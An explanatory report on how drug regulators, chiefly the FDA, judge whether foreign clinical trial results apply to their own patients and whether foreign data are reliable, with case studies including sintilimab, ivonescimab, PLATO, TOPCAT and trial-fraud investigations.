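Suppose kidney patients fall into two groups. In group A, the tablet prevents kidney failure in 10 more patients out of every 100 than the usual treatment does, a benefit of 10 points. In group B the benefit is only 2 points. If 70 percent of the patients in the foreign trial belong to group A, the trial will show an average benefit of

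0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points.

If only 30 percent of patients at home belong to group A, they would gain

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points.

Both numbers are right. (The same thing happens if testers try an AI model mostly in English but its users mostly write in Hindi.) But if the tablet's side effects did enough harm to cancel 5 points of benefit, the foreign regulator should approve it and the home regulator shouldn't, unless doctors could identify the patients in group A and give the tablet only to them.

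The mix of patients matters only because the tablet works better in one group. If it added 6 points in both groups, every country would gain 6 points. So a regulator who finds that the foreign patients were younger or thinner has found a problem only if age or weight also changes the drug's effect.

A regulator can redo the sum for its own population only if it knows which characteristic matters and the trial had enough patients of each kind. Suppose the trial had 1,000 patients, half of them on the tablet, and about half of all patients avoided kidney failure. The margin of error on the 7.6 points would be about 6 points either way, so the benefit would be fairly clear. The margin on the 4.4 points would be about 8, because that figure depends heavily on the 300 patients in group B, and the regulator could not rule out that the tablet does nothing for its population. The trial would also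 have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference in benefit between the groups, even though the tablet works five times better in one of them.

### What the rules ask for

The FDA decides under section 312.120 whether to accept a foreign trial as support for a drug. A separate rule, *Foreign data* (21 CFR 314.106, 2006), covers companies that seek approval on foreign data alone. The data must apply to the US population and US medical practice, the investigators must be of recognised competence, and the FDA must be able to treat the data as valid, after an inspection if it needs one. The agency applies this rule flexibly, and its reviewers have justified leniency on the grounds that patients lack good treatments, the disease is rare, or the drug belongs to a new class.

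The rule sets no minimum number of American trial participants. *Global approaches to drug development*, from the contract research firm IQVIA, describes a "20% rule" as conventional wisdom in the industry but notes that it conflicts with the regulations. FDA speakers at a 2025 symposium preferred to judge each case by the disease, the need and regional practice, according to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*.

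Two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation explain how to test applicability. The older one, E5, appeared in the United States as FDA's *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998). It divides the factors that might change a drug's effect into intrinsic ones, such as genes, age, weight and organ function, and extrinsic ones, such as diet, smoking, medical practice and the way doctors run trials. The foreign trials must first meet the home regulator's standards, including those for the comparison treatment and the outcome measured. Even if they do, the regulator may want a bridging study, which is run in the new region to link the foreign results to local patients.

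| Situation | Extra study under E5 |
|---|---|
| The drug is unlikely to vary between populations, and medical practice is similar | None |
| The drug may vary, but the populations are similar and related drugs behave alike in both | None |
| The drug may vary and the populations differ, but practice is similar and the class of drug is familiar | A controlled study of a measurable effect on the body |
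| Medical practice differs, the dose is in doubt, the class is unfamiliar, or the regulator has little experience with trials from that region | Usually a controlled clinical trial |

A drug's effect is more likely to vary between populations if the body clears the drug through a single enzyme that comes in different inherited versions, or if a small change in dose has a large effect. ACE inhibitors, for example, lower blood pressure less in Black patients. Sometimes a different dose solves the problem. Side effects may need a separate study. E5 suggests about 300 patients for serious side effects that affect around 1 percent of people, which gives about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

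Under the newer guideline, E17, a company runs one trial in several regions at once, under a single protocol, instead of finishing its trials in one region and then testing whether the results carry over to the next. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E17 on general principles for planning and design* (2017) recommends the same definitions of disease and, in principle, the same comparison treatment everywhere. Researchers usually randomise patients separately within each region and record anything likely to change the drug's effect.

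They can then look for the cause of any regional difference. If the kidney tablet seems to work better in Asia, and the Asian patients were sicker, researchers can compare equally sick patients in each region. If the difference disappears, severity explains it, and a very sick patient in Ohio should benefit as much as one in Osaka. E17 treats a region as a stand-in for factors like severity, many of them unknown.

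E17 recommends that no region dominate the trial, but it also calls it impractical to enroll enough people for a significant result in each region. A company that follows the guideline will therefore often have too few patients in any one country to prove that the drug works there. It can offer only a reasonable chance of noticing a large difference in the drug's effect between regions.

### Sintilimab

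The FDA's most public test of applicability concerned sintilimab, a cancer antibody that the Chinese company Innovent developed with Eli Lilly. It blocks PD-1, a protein that holds immune cells back from attacking tumours. Its main trial, ORIENT-11, took place entirely in China and enrolled 397 people with untreated, advanced non-squamous lung cancer. All received chemotherapy, two-thirds with sintilimab and the rest with a placebo. Singh (2022) reported in *FDA Opening Remarks* that patients on sintilimab typically went 8.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.0 months in the placebo group.

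That was a strong result, but American doctors already knew that adding a PD-1 antibody to chemotherapy helped. Before ORIENT-11 enrolled anyone, the FDA had approved Merck's pembrolizumab for the same use, after a trial in which it roughly halved the death rate. American patients needed to know whether sintilimab was as good as pembrolizumab, and ORIENT-11 didn't compare the two. Singh, who then headed the FDA division handling the application, argued that American doctors would have refused to take part in a trial without that comparison.

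She had other objections. The trial's main measure was the time before the cancer grew, while the FDA had approved most similar drugs because they lengthened survival. Compared with American lung cancer patients, the trial's patients were younger, more often male and less likely to have smoked. The investigators had little experience of international trials, and the FDA could inspect only a few hospitals. The sponsor also hadn't updated the consent form when the standard treatment changed.

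On 10 February 2022 the FDA's Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of mostly outside experts, voted 14 to 1 that the companies should have to run further trials to show that the results applied to American patients and medical care. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022), members were convinced that the drug was safe and effective in the trial and didn't expect it to behave very differently in Americans. The dissenter agreed that multi-regional trials are ideal but didn't think they should be a fixed condition of approval.

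The FDA rejected sintilimab the following month. Healio's *FDA rejects sintilimab with chemotherapy for nonsmall cell lung cancer* (2022) reported that the agency recommended a multi-regional trial to test whether the drug was no worse than standard treatment, with survival as one of the outcomes. The companies had offered a 150-patient study in China, Europe and the United States, but it would only have compared two doses of sintilimab.

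The FDA was probably right, mainly because the trial hadn't compared sintilimab with the drug Americans were taking. That objection has little to do with China, since a trial in Ohio with the same design would have had the same flaw. The objections about age, sex and smoking are weaker because the FDA didn't show that these differences change how well sintilimab works. In Innovent's *FDA Advisory Committee Votes to Recommend Additional Data for Sintilimab Submission*, the company's president answered that the trial had followed GCP and that the FDA had found no safety problem. Even if both claims are true, they don't answer the objection about the comparison drug.

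Singh said ORIENT-11 was one of at least 25 cancer programmes run only in China, many of them closely resembling earlier international trials. Mezher (2022) reports in *FDA officials, advisors cast doubt on foreign-only clinical strategy* that FDA officials told the panel the meeting's central issue was the use of single-country data.

### Ivonescimab

Ivonescimab is a harder case, because it may be better than what American patients have now. Akeso, the Chinese company behind penpulimab, designed it to block both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. In the Chinese trial HARMONi-2, it delayed the growth of lung cancer longer than pembrolizumab did. A new analysis in September 2026 showed that patients also lived longer, as Gardner reported in *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (2026). In another Chinese trial, HARMONi-6, patients with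 squamous lung cancer survived a median of 27.9 months on ivonescimab and chemotherapy, compared with 23.7 months on chemotherapy and a different PD-1 antibody, tislelizumab, according to CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026). Both trials compared the drug with a modern treatment, unlike ORIENT-11.

Summit Therapeutics, an American company, holds the US and European rights to ivonescimab. It first sought US approval for lung cancer patients whose tumors have a mutation in the EGFR gene and who have already taken a drug that targets it. The supporting trial, HARMONi, began as Akeso's trial in China, and Summit added patients from North America and Europe after Akeso had largely finished enrolling. By the main analysis, researchers had followed the Asian patients for a median of 32.7 months and the Western patients for only 9.2 months,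 according to BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny*.

Although 38 percent of the patients were Western, they contributed very little to the result. Of the 275 cases in which a patient's cancer grew or the patient died, 257 were in China. With only 18 cases elsewhere, even an apparent halving of the risk there would be compatible with a modest increase.

The FDA had warned Summit about this in March 2023 and again in May 2025. It rejected the application in November 2026, saying it couldn't establish that the drug worked in Americans. But it also found the delay in cancer growth modest given the added side effects, and the drug hadn't significantly lengthened survival. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.057, and the trial's design required less than 0.0448. The FDA might therefore have rejected ivonescimab even if every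 patient had been American.

Summit Therapeutics tried to answer the doubts by following the Western patients for longer. The hazard ratio is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference. Among Western patients, the ratio fell from 0.98 in the main analysis to 0.84 and then to 0.76. Summit pointed out that the ratio for Asian patients was also 0.76.

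The match is encouraging but less precise than it looks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Western patients ran from 0.52 to 1.10, so the drug might have nearly halved their death rate or slightly raised it. Follow-up in China had also ended earlier, when hospitals there closed their part of the trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety*. The FDA treated the new analysis as exploratory because Summit did it after the planned test had failed, and it recommended a new multi-regional trial.

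On 30 November Summit announced results from a better-balanced trial, HARMONi-3. The results were for a different group of patients, 603 people with untreated squamous lung cancer. BioSpace's *Summit shares rise 70% as ivonescimab beats Keytruda in lung cancer survival* reported that patients on ivonescimab and chemotherapy went a median of 10.4 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 6.4 months on pembrolizumab and chemotherapy. About 60 percent of these cancer progressions and deaths occurred in North America and Europe. The benefit was consistent between Asian and Western patients, according to Summit Therapeutics' *Ivonescimab Plus Chemo Demonstrates Statistically Significant & Clinically Meaningful PFS Improvement*, although it's too early to tell whether the drug lengthens survival.

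The Chinese HARMONi-6 trial had found a very similar result, 11.1 months against 6.9, according to Summit Therapeutics (2025). For squamous lung cancer, the results in Chinese patients seem to have predicted those in Western patients well. This is evidence against assuming that Chinese cancer data don't carry over, but doctors learned it only because somebody ran the international trial. Summit plans to take the new results to the FDA, whose latest decision on the drug was to reject it in November.

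### Why the American patients in PLATO did worse

Even a large international trial can leave a regulator unsure about its own patients. PLATO compared ticagrelor, AstraZeneca's drug for preventing blood clots, with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 18,624 people in 43 countries who had had a heart attack or unstable angina. The investigators reported in 2009 that 9.8 percent of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes within a year, compared with 11.7 percent on clopidogrel, a hazard ratio of 0.84. But among the 1,413 American patients, ticagrelor looked worse than clopidogrel, with a hazard ratio of 1.27 and a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.75.

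This could have been bad luck. If ticagrelor worked equally well everywhere, there was still about a one-in-seven chance that the American patients would seem to do worse on it. The chance of a result as bad as 1.27 was below 1 percent, which is harder to dismiss. But the investigators had compared the drug's effect across 33 sets of subgroups, where chance alone would produce one or two statistically significant differences, and they found three, including the one for region.

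Aspirin dose was another possible explanation. More than half of the American patients took at least 300 milligrams a day, but only about 2 percent of patients elsewhere did. Ticagrelor also looked worse than clopidogrel among the few patients abroad on high doses of aspirin, and better among Americans on low doses. E17 recommends checking for this kind of consistency. But the investigators had examined 37 possible explanations after seeing the results, and a search that wide can easily find one that fits by chance.

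AstraZeneca's own staff had monitored most of the foreign hospitals, while outside firms monitored the American ones, so critics suspected poor conduct abroad and thought the American result might be more trustworthy. But doctors and patients weren't supposed to know who was taking which drug, which would have made it hard to favour ticagrelor. The US Justice Department investigated the trial and closed the case in 2014 without taking action, though *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published new doubts about the data in 2024. Evidence of poor conduct is sometimes firmer. In the heart-failure trial TOPCAT, blood tests suggested that many patients in Russia hadn't taken the drug.

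The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011 with a prominent warning not to take more than 100 milligrams of aspirin a day with it. The warning was sensible even though the FDA didn't know whether aspirin explained the drug's weaker results in American patients. If it did, the warning solved the problem, and if it didn't, patients lost little by taking less aspirin. But if data from 1,413 Americans couldn't settle whether the drug worked in America, a regulator that insists on proof from patients in its own country will often be asking for something no company can supply.

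### Is the demand fair?

The demand looks hypocritical to many people because Western companies have long sold drugs around the world after testing them mainly on white patients. About 94 percent of the patients in the trial that established pembrolizumab with chemotherapy were white, and the FDA still approved the combination for all Americans. Singh objected to ORIENT-11 partly because racial minorities remain underrepresented in drug trials, but that objection applies at least as strongly to many Western trials.

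Other countries, though, also wanted local data. According to E5, which the FDA published in 1998, regulators had often asked companies to repeat all or much of their foreign research locally. At the sintilimab meeting, committee member Massimo Cristofanilli said that no country, including China, would accept data from a single foreign country, according to OncLive's *ODAC votes against frontline sintilimab chemo for nonsquamous NSCLC*. He exaggerated, since section 314.106 allows the FDA to do so. In China, too, companies have to decide when they can pool Chinese patients with other East Asians and when to analyze them separately, as DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* explains.

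No FDA advisory committee seems to have voted on a single-country trial since sintilimab. The closest case came in May 2025, when a committee reviewed glofitamab, a lymphoma drug from Roche, a Western company. The trial, STARGLO, enrolled 52 percent of its patients outside Asia but only 9 percent in the United States, according to Fierce Pharma's *Akeso, Summit's ivonescimab delayed progression of certain lung cancers*. The survival benefit appeared mainly in Asian patients. The committee voted 8 to 1 that the results didn't apply to Americans, and the FDA rejected the application that July. Chinese companies are therefore not the only ones expected to show that their results apply to Americans.

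The FDA is easiest to accuse of inconsistency when it makes exceptions. It has accepted foreign data for very novel treatments for patients with few options, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA nixes approvals based only on foreign data* noted, and it approved penpulimab for a cancer that is rare in the United States. The best defence of these exceptions is that such patients lose more by waiting, so it makes sense to accept a greater risk that the results won't carry over. Their lack of alternatives doesn't make a drug more likely to work in Americans. Americans would have lost little by waiting for sintilimab, because they already had several similar drugs.

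That defence justifies treating diseases differently, but not treating countries differently. If the FDA worries that the results of an all-Chinese trial may not apply to Black Americans, it should also worry about a Boston trial with hardly any Black patients.

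## Does weaker oversight produce less reliable data?

Many of the arguments for refusing or discounting foreign evidence depend on the claim that weaker oversight produces less reliable data. This is plausible but hard to test, because countries with weaker oversight often also have poorer hospitals, less experienced investigators and sicker patients. The ideal study would randomly assign similar hospitals to strict or light supervision by a regulator, then compare each hospital's records with what had happened to its patients. Nobody seems to have done such a study. Counting scandals doesn't help much either, because a regulator that seldom inspects will miss most misconduct.

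Bad data can also make a useless drug look good or a good drug look useless. The first can happen when somebody invents results or leaves out the failures. But if a hospital enrols people who don't have the disease, or who never take the tablets, patients on the drug will do no better than patients on the placebo, even if the drug works. Regulators usually worry more about being misled into thinking a useless drug works, but in TOPCAT, the best-documented regional failure in a large trial, the danger was that doctors would give up on a useful one.

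### TOPCAT

TOPCAT tested spironolactone, an old and cheap drug, in people with a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps fairly normally. An American government institute sponsored the trial, which enrolled 3,445 patients in six countries between 2006 and 2012. The main outcome was death from a cardiovascular cause, a cardiac arrest that the patient survived, or hospitalization for heart failure. The hazard ratio for the whole trial was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.77 to 1.04), so the trial did not clearly show that spironolactone worked. But the results differed greatly between the two halves of the trial.

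| | Americas | Russia and Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,767 | 1,678 |
| Hospitals | 188 | 45 |
| Main outcome on placebo, per 100 patients per year | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) | 1.10 (0.79 to 1.51) |
| High potassium, spironolactone against placebo | 25.2% against 8.9% | 11.8% against 9.4% |
| Had stopped the study drug by month 8 | 21.7% | 7.3% |

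The hazard ratios are the weakest evidence that something went wrong, though people usually cite them. If spironolactone worked equally well everywhere, a gap at least this large between them would appear by chance about one time in eight (interaction p = 0.12).

The placebo results are much more suspicious. Placebo patients in the Americas died or were hospitalized more than five times as often as those in Russia and Georgia, and spironolactone can't explain the difference because none of them were taking it. The death rate in Russia and Georgia was closer to that of the general population than to that of heart failure patients. Blood tests for a hormone that rises in heart failure suggested that patients there had a mild case or none, according to *Detection and Management of Geographic Disparities in the TOPCAT Trial*, an account of how the trial's safety board handled the problem. Nearly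 nine in ten of these patients had qualified for the trial because they had recently been hospitalized with heart failure, and no independent panel had checked those diagnoses.

Many patients also seem not to have taken the drug. Spironolactone raises potassium, but potassium hardly rose in Russia and Georgia, while it clearly rose in the Americas. In *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues tested stored blood samples for canrenone, which the body makes from spironolactone. Among patients who said they were taking the drug, 30 percent of the 66 Russians had no detectable canrenone, compared with 3 percent of the 76 North Americans. The samples came from a small part of the trial and from nobody in Georgia, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In PLATO, there was no such test to show whether the regional difference was real.

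Some patients in Russia and Georgia certainly took spironolactone, because about as many there as in the Americas stopped taking it because of breast tenderness or swelling, a well-known side effect. Missed tablets probably weren't the main problem. If the drug's true hazard ratio was 0.82 and 30 percent of patients never took it, the measured ratio should still have been about 0.87. Enrolling people without serious heart failure would have hidden more of the drug's effect, since it had little to prevent in them.

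It is less clear that weak local oversight was to blame. The protocol, the sponsor and the safety board were the same in every country, and nobody measured how closely Russian or Georgian officials supervised the hospitals. Haste is another possible cause. The trial started behind schedule and then enrolled quickly in those two countries, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Disparities* (2016). The average hospital there recruited 37 patients, against 9 in the Americas. By the time anyone noticed the problem, the two countries had enrolled a large share of the patients. The American organisers could have noticed sooner, so this was partly a failure of the sponsor's own monitoring.

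Regional differences don't always make a trial's results unreliable. Patients and their outcomes also varied a good deal between regions in PARAGON-HF, which tested another drug for the same kind of heart failure, but Tromp (2021) found no significant regional difference in how well the drug worked.

### FDA inspections at home and abroad

The FDA's inspections give a more reassuring picture of foreign hospitals. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) covers 2,836 routine inspections for drug applications between 2017 and 2023, mostly of investigators. The FDA found no action was needed after 84.5 percent of the 827 foreign inspections and 79.8 percent of the 2,009 domestic ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

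The timing of the inspections doesn't seem to explain the foreign sites' better record. Faults became rarer over the seven years, and the FDA cut back its foreign inspections during the pandemic, so a larger share of the foreign inspections probably came from the earlier years, when faults were more common. Without that imbalance, foreign sites might have looked even better.

The FDA rarely recorded violations serious enough for official action, either abroad (four, or 0.5 percent) or in the United States (five, or 0.2 percent). With only nine cases, the true foreign rate could be anywhere from half to seven times the domestic rate.

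But a regulator can't conclude from these figures that foreign data are as reliable as American data. The FDA picks sites by risk, and it may choose foreign sites for different reasons than American ones. It normally announces routine visits, which gives staff time to tidy up. McGuire and her colleagues left out sites that refused an inspection, which may have the most to hide. They also left out inspections prompted by complaints, which lead to most of the serious findings, and remote reviews, most of which concerned foreign sites.

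The study also treats all foreign countries as one group, so good results from western Europe could hide bad ones from countries with hardly any inspectors. FDA inspectors can also miss problems at a hospital, as the comparison with European inspections showed.

The inspections are still evidence against the simpler claim that foreign hospitals whose data appear in American drug applications usually keep visibly worse records than American ones. Inspectors would probably have noticed such a difference, even on announced visits.

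### Trials in richer and poorer countries

Another approach is to check whether trials of the same treatment produce different results in different places. *Comparative effect sizes in randomised trials* (Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis, 2013) did this for 139 medical questions, using 1,297 trials that counted deaths. It compared trials from countries with developed economies and a long tradition of clinical research, such as the United States, Japan and western European countries, with trials from less developed countries, including China and India.

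For each question, researchers divided the relative risk of death in the richer countries' trials by the relative risk in the poorer countries' trials. A result above 1 means the new treatment looked better in the poorer countries. The average was 1.12 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.18). At that average, a treatment that had no effect on deaths in the richer countries' trials would seem to cut the risk of death by about 11 percent in the poorer countries' trials. Few effective treatments reduce the risk by much more than that, so an error of this size could get a useless drug approved.

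The two groups of trials agreed within the margin of error on all but 11 of the 139 questions. In those 11, the poorer countries' trials were always more favourable. Chance alone would have produced about seven disagreements, with the poorer countries' trials more favourable in roughly half of them.

Some of the difference may be real. Steroids given before a premature birth saved more babies in poorer countries, where 33 percent of babies in the comparison groups died, compared with 16 percent in richer ones. Babies at greater risk may have had more to gain. But Panagiotou and colleagues think selective reporting is also a likely cause, because researchers in countries without a strong research tradition may find it harder to publish a disappointing result. Small trials had suggested that antioxidants cut the odds of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, by more than 60 percent,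 but a large trial later found no benefit.

A reviewer who had only the published papers could not have told which group of trials was more likely to have exaggerated results. Where the two groups disagreed about deaths, the safeguards to keep doctors from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get were unclear or inadequate in 30 percent of the poorer countries' trials and 27 percent of the richer countries' trials.

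This matters less for drug approvals than it first seems. The typical trial had little more than 100 patients and appeared in the 1990s, and few regulators would approve a drug on such evidence. Selective publication should also mislead a regulator less than a reader of journals, because a company has to submit results it would rather not publish. Panagiotou and colleagues sorted countries by wealth and research tradition, not by how closely anyone supervised the trials. They also excluded eastern Europe, so their results have no bearing on what happened in TOPCAT.

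In *Psychotherapy for adult depression in low- and middle-income countries*, Tong, Miguel and colleagues (2023) found a much larger gap in trials of talking therapies. They compared 300 trials from North America, Europe and Australia with 105 from the rest of the world. Therapy improved depression by 0.57 standard deviations in the Western trials and by 1.10 in the others.

Most of this gap seems to come from how researchers ran the trials. The effect was 0.69 in the non-Western trials with the soundest methods and 1.93 in those with the weakest. The 0.69 isn't quite comparable with the Western figure of 0.57, which includes badly run trials too. One common fault was dropping people from the analysis if they left the trial early. Patients know whether they are getting therapy and often rate their own mood, so careless methods can inflate the results much more easily than in a drug trial that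 counts deaths.

Judging these trials by their methods would therefore have worked better than judging them by country. But reviewers rely on researchers' own descriptions of their methods, and a researcher who makes up patients can also describe excellent methods.

### False data at one medical journal

Somebody has to look at individual patients' data to find invented patients. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with one row per patient for 153 of them, but only the manuscript with its summary tables for the other 373.

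Carlisle (2021), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reported false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets of individual patient data (44 percent) and in 6 of the other 373 (2 percent). He judged 40 of the 153 so badly flawed that he called them "zombie" trials. The usual warning signs in the spreadsheets were blocks of repeated patients, impossible values and patterns that real measurements wouldn't produce.

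The 44 percent figure can't be applied to all trials, because the journal didn't choose at random whose spreadsheets to request. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) explain in *Risk of bias and problematic trials* that from March 2019 the journal routinely requested them from the countries that submitted the most trials, and from any author whose paper it had provisionally accepted. It chose those countries for the number of papers they sent, not because it suspected them, but they turned out to have high rates of false data, so the policy probably pushed the 44 percent up.

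The 2 percent is even less believable as an estimate of how often researchers invent data. If one in five of the 373 trials without spreadsheets contained false data, Carlisle caught six of about 75. Bramley and colleagues re-examined 209 of the later submissions and found that all 35 trials bad enough to deserve retraction had come with individual patients' data.

The usual marks of a respectable trial did not help identify the unsound ones. Of the 35 unsound trials, 33 were publicly registered before they began, about the same share as among the other trials. On a standard checklist for bias, trials that deserved retraction scored badly less often than trials with milder problems. Each of the 35 took place at a single hospital, as did nearly all the sound trials.

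Carlisle's results also varied a lot between countries. These are the five that submitted the most trials:

| Country | Trials with patients' data | With false data |
|---|---|---|
| China | 56 | 27 (48%) |
| South Korea | 22 | 7 (32%) |
| India | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Japan | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Egypt | 10 | 9 (90%) |

Some of these samples are tiny, and one man judged whether each trial had false data, knowing where it came from. Subtracting these five countries' trials from the total leaves 41 from all other countries, and 14 of those, about a third, also had false data.

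Regulators should be careful about applying these rates to drug applications. Companies funded only about 3 percent of the trials that Bramley and colleagues studied. Most of the trials were small academic projects at one hospital, probably without a drug company's monitors. They have more in common with China's investigator-initiated trials than with a large international trial like HARMONi-3. But a regulator that accepts an early result from a single hospital and sees only a summary is in the same position as Carlisle was with the 373 trials.

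### How large falsification cases came to light

On 22 July 2015, China's drug regulator, then called the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), told the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own trial data. They could withdraw an application if they found a problem. If a company did not withdraw and inspectors then found false data, the regulator would refuse all the company's applications for three years, according to *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*, an article on the fees of research coordinators in Chinese trials. A hospital that had committed fraud would lose its right to run trials.

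By January 2016, companies had withdrawn most of the applications and the regulator had rejected a few, for a total of 1,184. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Over 1,000 Chinese NDAs rejected* (2016) reported this as 81 percent of the applications, excluding 165 for drugs that didn't need trials. News reports soon claimed that 80 percent of Chinese trial data were fraudulent.

The CFDA rightly disputed that. Officials said some companies had withdrawn applications because of false data, but others had done so because they had broken good clinical practice rules or couldn't trace incomplete records, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *CFDA* (2016). Fierce Pharma's *CFDA disputes claim that 80% of Chinese trials faked data* reports that most of the applications were for generic drugs. A company with a minor generic and poorly kept records had little reason to risk a three-year ban by defending them. Foreign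 companies also withdrew some applications for imported drugs, according to Ropes & Gray's *China FDA Clarifies Legal Consequences of Clinical Trial Data Inspections* (2016).

The regulator's own figure, by contrast, was misleadingly low. It had rejected 30 applications over the authenticity of their data, which an official described as about 2 percent of the total, according to Shine's *30 new drugs rejected on falsified data*. But it had verified only 117 applications by then, so 26 percent of those checked had failed. Companies had also chosen to defend these applications, knowing the penalty. The true rate of falsification among all 1,622 is unknown but was surely well above 2 percent.

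The campaign is better evidence about oversight than a comparison between countries, because the penalties changed while the country stayed the same. Companies had filed a great deal of data that they wouldn't defend once a false claim could lose them three years of business. That suggests weak enforcement had let poor data through. It also means figures from before 2015 are a bad guide to Chinese trials now.

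In India, the best-known case involved GVK Biosciences, a contract research firm that tested generic drugs for many companies. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at its Hyderabad site had been manipulating volunteers' heart tracings for at least five years. The EMA reviewed the drugs that depended on the site's studies and in 2015 recommended suspending about 700 products, counting each form and strength separately. It spared drugs that had enough supporting data from elsewhere, and it had no evidence that any of the suspended products had harmed patients or failed to work. European regulators had relied on the site for years before anyone noticed the manipulation, which undermined hundreds of approvals because so many companies used the same firm.

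A more recent case concerns animal tests. Medical device makers often pay a laboratory to check that their materials don't poison or irritate living tissue. In a letter of 12 June 2026 to one such laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, the FDA concluded that the laboratory had copied results between studies or submitted data that were falsified or otherwise invalid. Tissue samples from rabbits in different studies had identical results, although the studies tested different parts of devices. Guinea pigs in separate tests had the same weights, and some gained weight at a nearly constant rate, which living animals don't do. The laboratory partly blamed a pathologist who had since resigned.

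Any one of these reports might have looked fine on its own, but the agency could see the copying because it held reports from many studies and compared them. According to FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, it now rejects all data from that laboratory and from two others in China until they fix the problems.

Testing firms in the United States have had record-keeping failures too. FDA inspectors at a Eurofins laboratory in Pennsylvania saw a microbiologist fail to record results, and the company admitted that some analysts had been recording them selectively, according to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins' selective recording that 'compromises' data*. That laboratory tested drugs and their ingredients for contamination, not patients. None of these cases shows how common falsification is in any country, because nobody knows how many similar laboratories and hospitals falsified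 data without being caught.

### Country, oversight or raw data

A trial's country gives some indication of whether its data are reliable, but it is a poor basis for deciding which trials to accept. In Carlisle's sample, a trial from Egypt was much more likely to contain false data than one from Japan. But if the journal had refused every Chinese trial that came with patients' data, it would have rejected 29 in which Carlisle found no false data and kept 40 false ones from other countries. Refusing trials from all five countries in the table would have removed 53 of the 67 false trials, but also 59 in which he found no false data.

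Oversight probably affects the reliability of data more than country does, and China's campaign suggests that penalties in particular change what companies are willing to submit. But nobody has measured oversight well enough to predict reliability from it. Studies that compare places use wealth, region or nationality instead, so they give a regulator little basis for judging how well a hospital is supervised.

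Access to the raw data was by far the most useful of the three. It helps someone find trouble rather than predict it, and Carlisle can't have found everything, since a careful forger could produce a spreadsheet with no repeated rows. But because each trial is checked separately, an honest hospital in Cairo can show that its data are sound. A regulator could ask for patients' data from every important trial, wherever it took place, and use the country only to decide which trials to examine first.

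Checking the raw data would not have exposed the problem in TOPCAT. The Russian hospitals' records listed patients as having heart failure and taking their tablets, and the trial's results matched those records. Blood samples showed otherwise, and the researchers had them only because they had arranged to store some during the trial.

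## Can a regulator check evidence from a distance?

A hospital can email its raw data anywhere in the world. Checking whether the data describe real patients is harder, because somebody usually has to compare them with the hospital's own records.

### What only a visit shows

Suppose an FDA inspector visits a Shanghai hospital that enrolled 40 people in a trial of the kidney tablet. The inspector checks the data and consent forms against the hospital's files and asks the doctor and other staff how they followed the protocol, according to *Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The visit covers only one doctor's work on one trial, so a clean inspection is weak evidence about the hospital's other trials.

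The FDA can do some of this without travelling. In a remote regulatory assessment, its staff request documents, hold video meetings with people at the site or, less often, watch live video of the premises. The agency began assessing trials this way during the pandemic and had completed 321 assessments by March 2023. Most covered studies of how the body absorbs a drug. Companies use these studies to show that a generic matches the original. Only 50 of the assessments completed in fiscal years 2020 and 2021 covered ordinary trial investigators, according to the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2021 Metrics*.

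GAO interviewed 15 of the FDA's roughly 100 trial inspectors. Nine preferred visits and none preferred remote assessments. Seven said that getting and reading the documents could take at least as long as a visit. More seriously, some said that a site with days to answer a request can edit documents or write new ones before sending them.

An inspector at the hospital can ask for a chart without warning and see it minutes later. The inspector can also notice that 40 patients' consent forms seem to be signed in the same handwriting, or ask a nurse about a blood-pressure reading while the doctor is out of the room. The FDA doesn't consider a remote assessment equivalent to an inspection.

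Remote checks suit ethics committees better, because these committees keep a standard set of documents that the FDA can request all at once. The agency began testing remote checks of them in 2023. But a committee's minutes can look thorough even if it barely discussed the trial.

### How often the FDA looks

The FDA's inspections of clinical research peaked in fiscal year 2017 and then fell by nearly half. The pandemic caused much of the drop, but the agency still did 354 fewer inspections in fiscal year 2022 than in 2019, even though companies submitted about as many applications. It was short of inspectors, with almost one post in five vacant that year, and a recruit can need up to a year before working alone. Officials and inspectors told GAO that low pay and heavy travel made it hard to recruit and keep people. By November 2023 only six posts were empty, and the FDA had chosen someone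 for each.

No law requires the FDA to inspect trial sites, and the agency has no complete list of them. One partial database contains more than 350,000 investigators. The FDA learns about most sites when a company applies to sell a drug, and those applications have review deadlines. When inspectors are scarce, the agency postpones routine checks of the ethics committees that oversee ongoing trials to help meet those deadlines, even though these checks could still protect participants.

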